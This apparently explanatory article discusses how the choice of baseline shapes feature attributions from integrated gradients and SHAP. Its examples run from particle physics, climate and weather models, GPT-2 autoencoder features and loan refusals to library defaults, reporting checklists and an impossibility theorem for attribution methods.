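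To test the rankings, they retrained the network on only the top $k$ features. Features ranked with the averaged baselines gave higher accuracy than those ranked with a zero baseline until $k$ reached about 15. This supports using averaged baselines to select features, but is weaker evidence of which features the original network used. An ablation test showed no clear pattern, probably because many of the features carried overlapping information.

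Their second baseline used the same 200 events but weighted each process by how often it occurs in real collisions. Total transverse momentum ranked first with every baseline, including zeros, so that finding is fairly secure. The masses of the particle jets ranked in the top five with zeros and with equal weights, but much lower with realistic weights. Bardhan and colleagues point out that these masses hardly separate signal from background, which seems to favour the weighted baseline. But the network may still use the masses in combination with other features, and the weighted baseline did only slightly better in the retraining test.

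Every signal event is compared with the same 200 references, so the method is static, and it is stochastic unless someone saves the events. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. If two processes accounted for nearly all real background collisions, about 40 of the 200 events would carry nearly all the weight. Drawing more events from the common processes would make better use of the same computation.

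### Geoscience: means, forecasts and ensemble members

Mamalakis and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as a choice of scientific question. A baseline can also test what a network has learned, as their use of a 2025 map as the baseline shows. That map contained a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the tropical Pacific, which the 2022 map being explained did not match. If the network had relied on this natural fluctuation, the region should have had large attributions. Neither attribution method highlighted the region, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore the fluctuation, as its task required.

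In weather forecasting, the choice of reference is less obvious because the atmosphere has no "null" state. Higgs and colleagues suggest three candidates, depending on the aim. The questions and classifications in the table follow from how one would use each candidate.

| Baseline | Question | Static or dynamic | Deterministic or stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weather for the calendar date | What is unusual for the time of year? | dynamic, but shared by inputs with the same date | deterministic |
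| A reference forecast | Why does this forecast differ from that one? | dynamic if each input has its own reference | deterministic |
| Another member of the ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions | Why do these two forecasts diverge? | usually dynamic | stochastic if chosen at random |

An average baseline may be a state that never occurs. Averaging many weather maps smooths away the storms, and a network trained on real states may respond oddly to the result. A forecast or an ensemble member is a more realistic baseline, but the states between it and the input may still be unrealistic. IG follows a straight line from baseline to input, so the midpoint can be a blend of two storms that no atmosphere would produce.

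Higgs and colleagues also give an example of how preprocessing can change what a baseline represents. They trained a network to imitate the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations. In the original units, the system never visits the all-zero state in its long-run behaviour. After standardisation, zero is the mean state. A method with an implicit zero baseline therefore makes a different comparison after standardisation, even if the explanation code stays the same.

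### Language models: features that are mostly zero

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, extracted 32,768 such features from GPT-2 Small and trained classifiers on them to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. About 87% of the feature values are zero. A zero baseline would give all of those values zero attribution, so the researchers used the mean of 100 training rows as the baseline for integrated gradients (IG).

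Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 1 to a feature that has the value 2 in 13% of sentences and 0 in the rest, so its mean is 0.26.

| Feature in this sentence | Attribution with zero baseline | Attribution with mean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 2 | 1.74 |
| Inactive | 0 | −0.26 |

With a mean baseline, the absence of a positive feature counts slightly against the sentence. This is right for measuring how the review differs from a usual one. A zero baseline would be reasonable here for measuring only what the active features contributed, since zero means that a feature is off.

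Even with the mean baseline, the explanations were poor at detecting absence. Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, then checked whether SHAP ranked the changed features above the others. A changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time for additions and 52% for deletions, compared with 50% for guessing. One possible reason, illustrated in the table, is that in a linear model a feature gets the same attribution, $-0.26$ here, in every sentence where it is inactive, whether or not the word that would have activated it was deleted.

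### A refused applicant who needs a repeatable reason

An applicant who asks twice why they were refused should get the same reason, but repeatability does not by itself make the reason a good one. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a 35-year-old whose loan application was refused by a model. The data contain both age and "life stage", and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. Kernel SHAP ranked life stage as the top reason, with an attribution of 0.23. To compute this, it evaluated the model on impossible people, such as a 35-year-old in the life stage "older".

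Lee and colleagues' method allows only combinations that are consistent with the structure of the data. With this restriction, life stage got an attribution of exactly zero and age became the top reason. They used every background row and every coalition in both calculations, so sampling did not cause the change, and a bank that reran the original explanation would have got the same answer.

The model may well use the life-stage column, so attributing the decision to life stage rather than age is not necessarily wrong. However, the applicant cannot change one without changing the other. A simpler remedy would be to treat the two columns as a single feature, so that both values always come from the same person and credit no longer has to be divided between them.

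Following the six steps for the rest of its choice, the bank uses accepted applicants as the reference, because the applicant wants to know why the model refused them and accepted others. If explaining the model takes little compute, the bank can use all accepted applicants and avoid sampling error. Otherwise it should draw a sample and save the sampled rows with the model version, since the same seed may select different rows once the table changes. It should also call a feature the main reason only if its attribution exceeds the next largest by more than the sampling error.

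### Fair comparisons

Researchers should vary either the attribution method or the baseline in a comparison and hold the other fixed. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that otherwise a difference that comes from using two baselines to ask different questions will look like a difference between methods.

*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of small models with known correct attributions, uses a baseline of zeros unless it specifies another, and derives the correct attributions relative to the same baseline. For a linear model, the correct attribution is $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, where $b_i$ is the baseline value of feature $i$. A perfect method run with the mean row as its baseline would therefore score poorly, because the correct attributions were derived from a different baseline. A good score shows that a method works with the benchmark's baseline, but doesn't show that the baseline suits a particular purpose.

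Some methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), don't let the user set a baseline. LRP passes the prediction back through the network in shares, and Higgs and colleagues explain that its different rules for dividing those shares imply different baselines. On the Lorenz network, multiplying each input by its gradient gave attributions that had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP's under two of the rules but only 0.68 under a third.

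For the gradient shortcut, there is a way round this. Define a new model $h(u)=f(b+u)$ whose input is the difference $u=x-b$. Zero for $h$ is the same as $b$ for $f$, and the shortcut becomes

$$(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Xie and Al-Moubayed use this formula to give the shortcut the same baseline as IG. They match SHAP's baseline less closely, because SHAP averaged over the 100 background rows while IG used the mean of those rows. These two choices are equivalent for a linear classifier but not in general for the small neural network they also tested. On that network, IG agreed strongly with the gradient shortcut but only moderately with SHAP. Some of that gap may come from the difference in baselines, and running IG against the same 100 rows would show how much.

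Sarpong and Commey propose investigating such disagreements by first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. The next steps are to compare the methods' value functions and baselines, and to measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. A disagreement is a real difference between the methods only if it remains after these checks.

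Agreement between methods needs similar caution. Xie and Al-Moubayed changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on its output. Methods that produced similar rankings matched these effects poorly.

Comparing baselines also requires matching the amount of computation. For example, 300 gradients are enough for 300 steps from one baseline, 50 steps from each of six, or one gradient for each of 300 random baselines. Using 300 steps for each of the six takes 1,800 gradients, and a better score might come from the extra computation. The difference is larger with Kernel SHAP, where evaluating 1,024 coalitions takes 1,024 model evaluations with one baseline and 102,400 with a background of 100 rows.

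Comparing methods at a single equal budget can still mislead, because a fixed baseline may need only 50 steps while the average over a distribution is still noisy after 300. Reporting scores at several budgets is more informative. A gap that closes as the budget grows probably came from approximation error, while one that remains after both scores have levelled off is more likely due to the baseline. Ablation scores should also be computed with several replacement values, since *Back to the Baseline* found that the choice of replacement changes which method scores best.

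### What the software does by default

Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses zero for every input value if the user gives no baseline. This default is static and deterministic, but what zero represents depends on the preprocessing.

Captum users who supply their own baseline can make it static or dynamic through its shape. A single number or a single row serves as the baseline for every input in the batch. A table with as many rows as the batch pairs each input with its own row, so passing 50 training rows with 50 inputs compares each input with one row instead of averaging over all 50.

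SHAP has no default reference for tabular data, so the user supplies a background data set and the library averages over it. By default, it reduces any background of more than 100 rows to 100. A bank that supplies 5,000 accepted applicants will get explanations based on 100 of them unless it raises `max_samples`. Xie and Al-Moubayed set this limit explicitly for that reason. A proposed change to the library, *improve transparency concerning background samples* (CloseChoice, 2024), would log a warning when the library reduces the background.

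The SHAP documentation describes 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 background rows as reasonable. These sizes are hardly interchangeable when the rows are drawn at random, because the sampling error with one row is about 30 times as large as with 1,000. A single row can make sense if the user chose it deliberately.

The defaults also affect comparisons between the two libraries. Someone who runs IG in Captum and SHAP on the same model with default settings compares the input with zeros in Captum and with a sample of the data in SHAP.

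### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution, and fill it in for a model that predicts loan default. In the table below, the middle column gives their example and the last column lists suggested additions about the baseline.

| Item | Credit-risk example | Worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Boosted decision trees; probability of default for one applicant | Average output over the baseline rows |
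| 2. Features | 14 columns | Any columns treated as one feature |
| 3. Baseline | 1,000 reference rows from the training data | How someone chose the rows, where they are stored, and whether all applicants share them |
| 4. Value function | Absent features filled from the reference rows | Why this suits the question better than conditional filling |
| 5. Path or coalitions | TreeSHAP's exact calculation | – |
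| 6. Axioms | Completeness and six others | – |
| 7. Approximation | Exact; no sampling error | Standard error from using 1,000 rows |
| 8. Sanity check | Little similarity to attributions from a model with random weights | – |
| 9. Faithfulness or stability | Infidelity of 0.012 when adding slight noise | Results with a second baseline |
| 10. Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 | Whether the baseline creates impossible applicants |

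Infidelity measures how far the attributions are from predicting the change in output when the input changes.

In the example, the seventh entry's claim of "no sampling error" is misleading unless the 1,000 rows are themselves the intended comparison. TreeSHAP is exact for the rows it receives, but if those rows are a random sample, another 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions. The ninth entry is also incomplete because, under the checklist, it should report a measure of stability as well as one of faithfulness. Repeating the explanation with other samples of 1,000 rows would provide both an estimate of the sampling error and the missing measure of stability.

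Sarpong and Commey's second example applies IG with a blurred baseline to an image classifier. It gives the width of the blur but not the model's output at the blurred photograph, which a reader needs to compare attribution totals between photographs.

The baseline entry can be short. For the running example, it could read: "The baseline is the whole background, rows $(0,4)$ and $(4,0)$, and is the same for every input. The average output over these rows is 0, and the attributions are $(2,4)$. The calculation uses both rows, so it has no sampling error. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions are $(3,3)$, so the second feature's larger attribution depends on the choice of baseline."

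### A limit that no choice of baseline removes

The refused applicant may also ask whether a higher income would have helped. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot guarantee a correct answer, whichever of the usual baselines the bank chooses.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and baseline values. IG and SHAP have both properties. The user sees the attributions for one input and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. For instance, the output might rise with the feature or fall. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models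 with the first behaviour, that the user correctly decides for it, and let sensitivity be the same for the second behaviour. Then, for any rule that turns attributions into a decision,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, which already reaches this limit. No way of reading the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must have some probability of lying outside the interval around the feature's current value, as a row of zeros or a sample of training data usually does. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that behave as specified inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

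A single feature is enough to illustrate the proof. Let the input be 2 and the baseline 0. For feature values $t$ between 1.5 and 2.5, one model outputs $t$ and another outputs $4-t$. The first output increases with $t$ and the second decreases, but both equal 2 at the input. Let both models output $-1$ at the baseline, and join the pieces with straight lines. By completeness, the attribution is $2-(-1)=3$ for both models, so it does not show whether raising the feature would raise the output.

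A baseline of 1 would distinguish these two models, but it would fail for another pair that agrees at 1 and at 2. Adding a second baseline doesn't remove the problem, because with one feature, each baseline gives identical attributions for any two models that agree at the input and at both baselines, even if they differ in between. The theorem doesn't apply to a baseline inside the interval. With a baseline of 1.5, the attributions are $0.5$ and $-0.5$, but the explanation is then little more than a direct test of a small change.

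The theorem covers the worst case over many possible models, so it does not show that attributions mislead for any particular trained network. It also does not address whether methods agree, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that disagreement is unavoidable. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result. For a simple family of one-feature models, with random coefficients and a suitable baseline, the attribution and the model's slope have different signs in a quarter to a half of cases.

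Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. For IG, setting the baseline to each feature's minimum generally worked better than setting it to zeros, which were the feature means in the tabular data. They say that nobody could have known this in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

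In the first of those tests, part of the difference between the baselines may come from how the paper interprets the attributions. It takes a large positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output, which it says is consistent with how others have used attributions. In a linear model with the mean as its baseline, the attribution is $w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, where $\bar x_i$ is the feature's mean. A feature with a positive weight and a value below the mean gets a negative attribution, so the sign is wrong for about half of inputs even though the explanation is exact. The minimum baseline avoids this problem because no value lies below the minimum. Dividing the attribution by $x_i-\bar x_i$ would also recover the weight in a linear model, but the theorem implies that no such repair works for all the models it covers.

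Several options remain. Attributions do identify the behaviour of linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the bank can raise the income in the application, leave the other features alone, and run the model again. To check whether a feature matters at all, it can try several random values. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, $n$ random trials within a range of $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

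$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and never report an effect that isn't there. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials find the effect 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 model evaluations for a detection rate above 90%.
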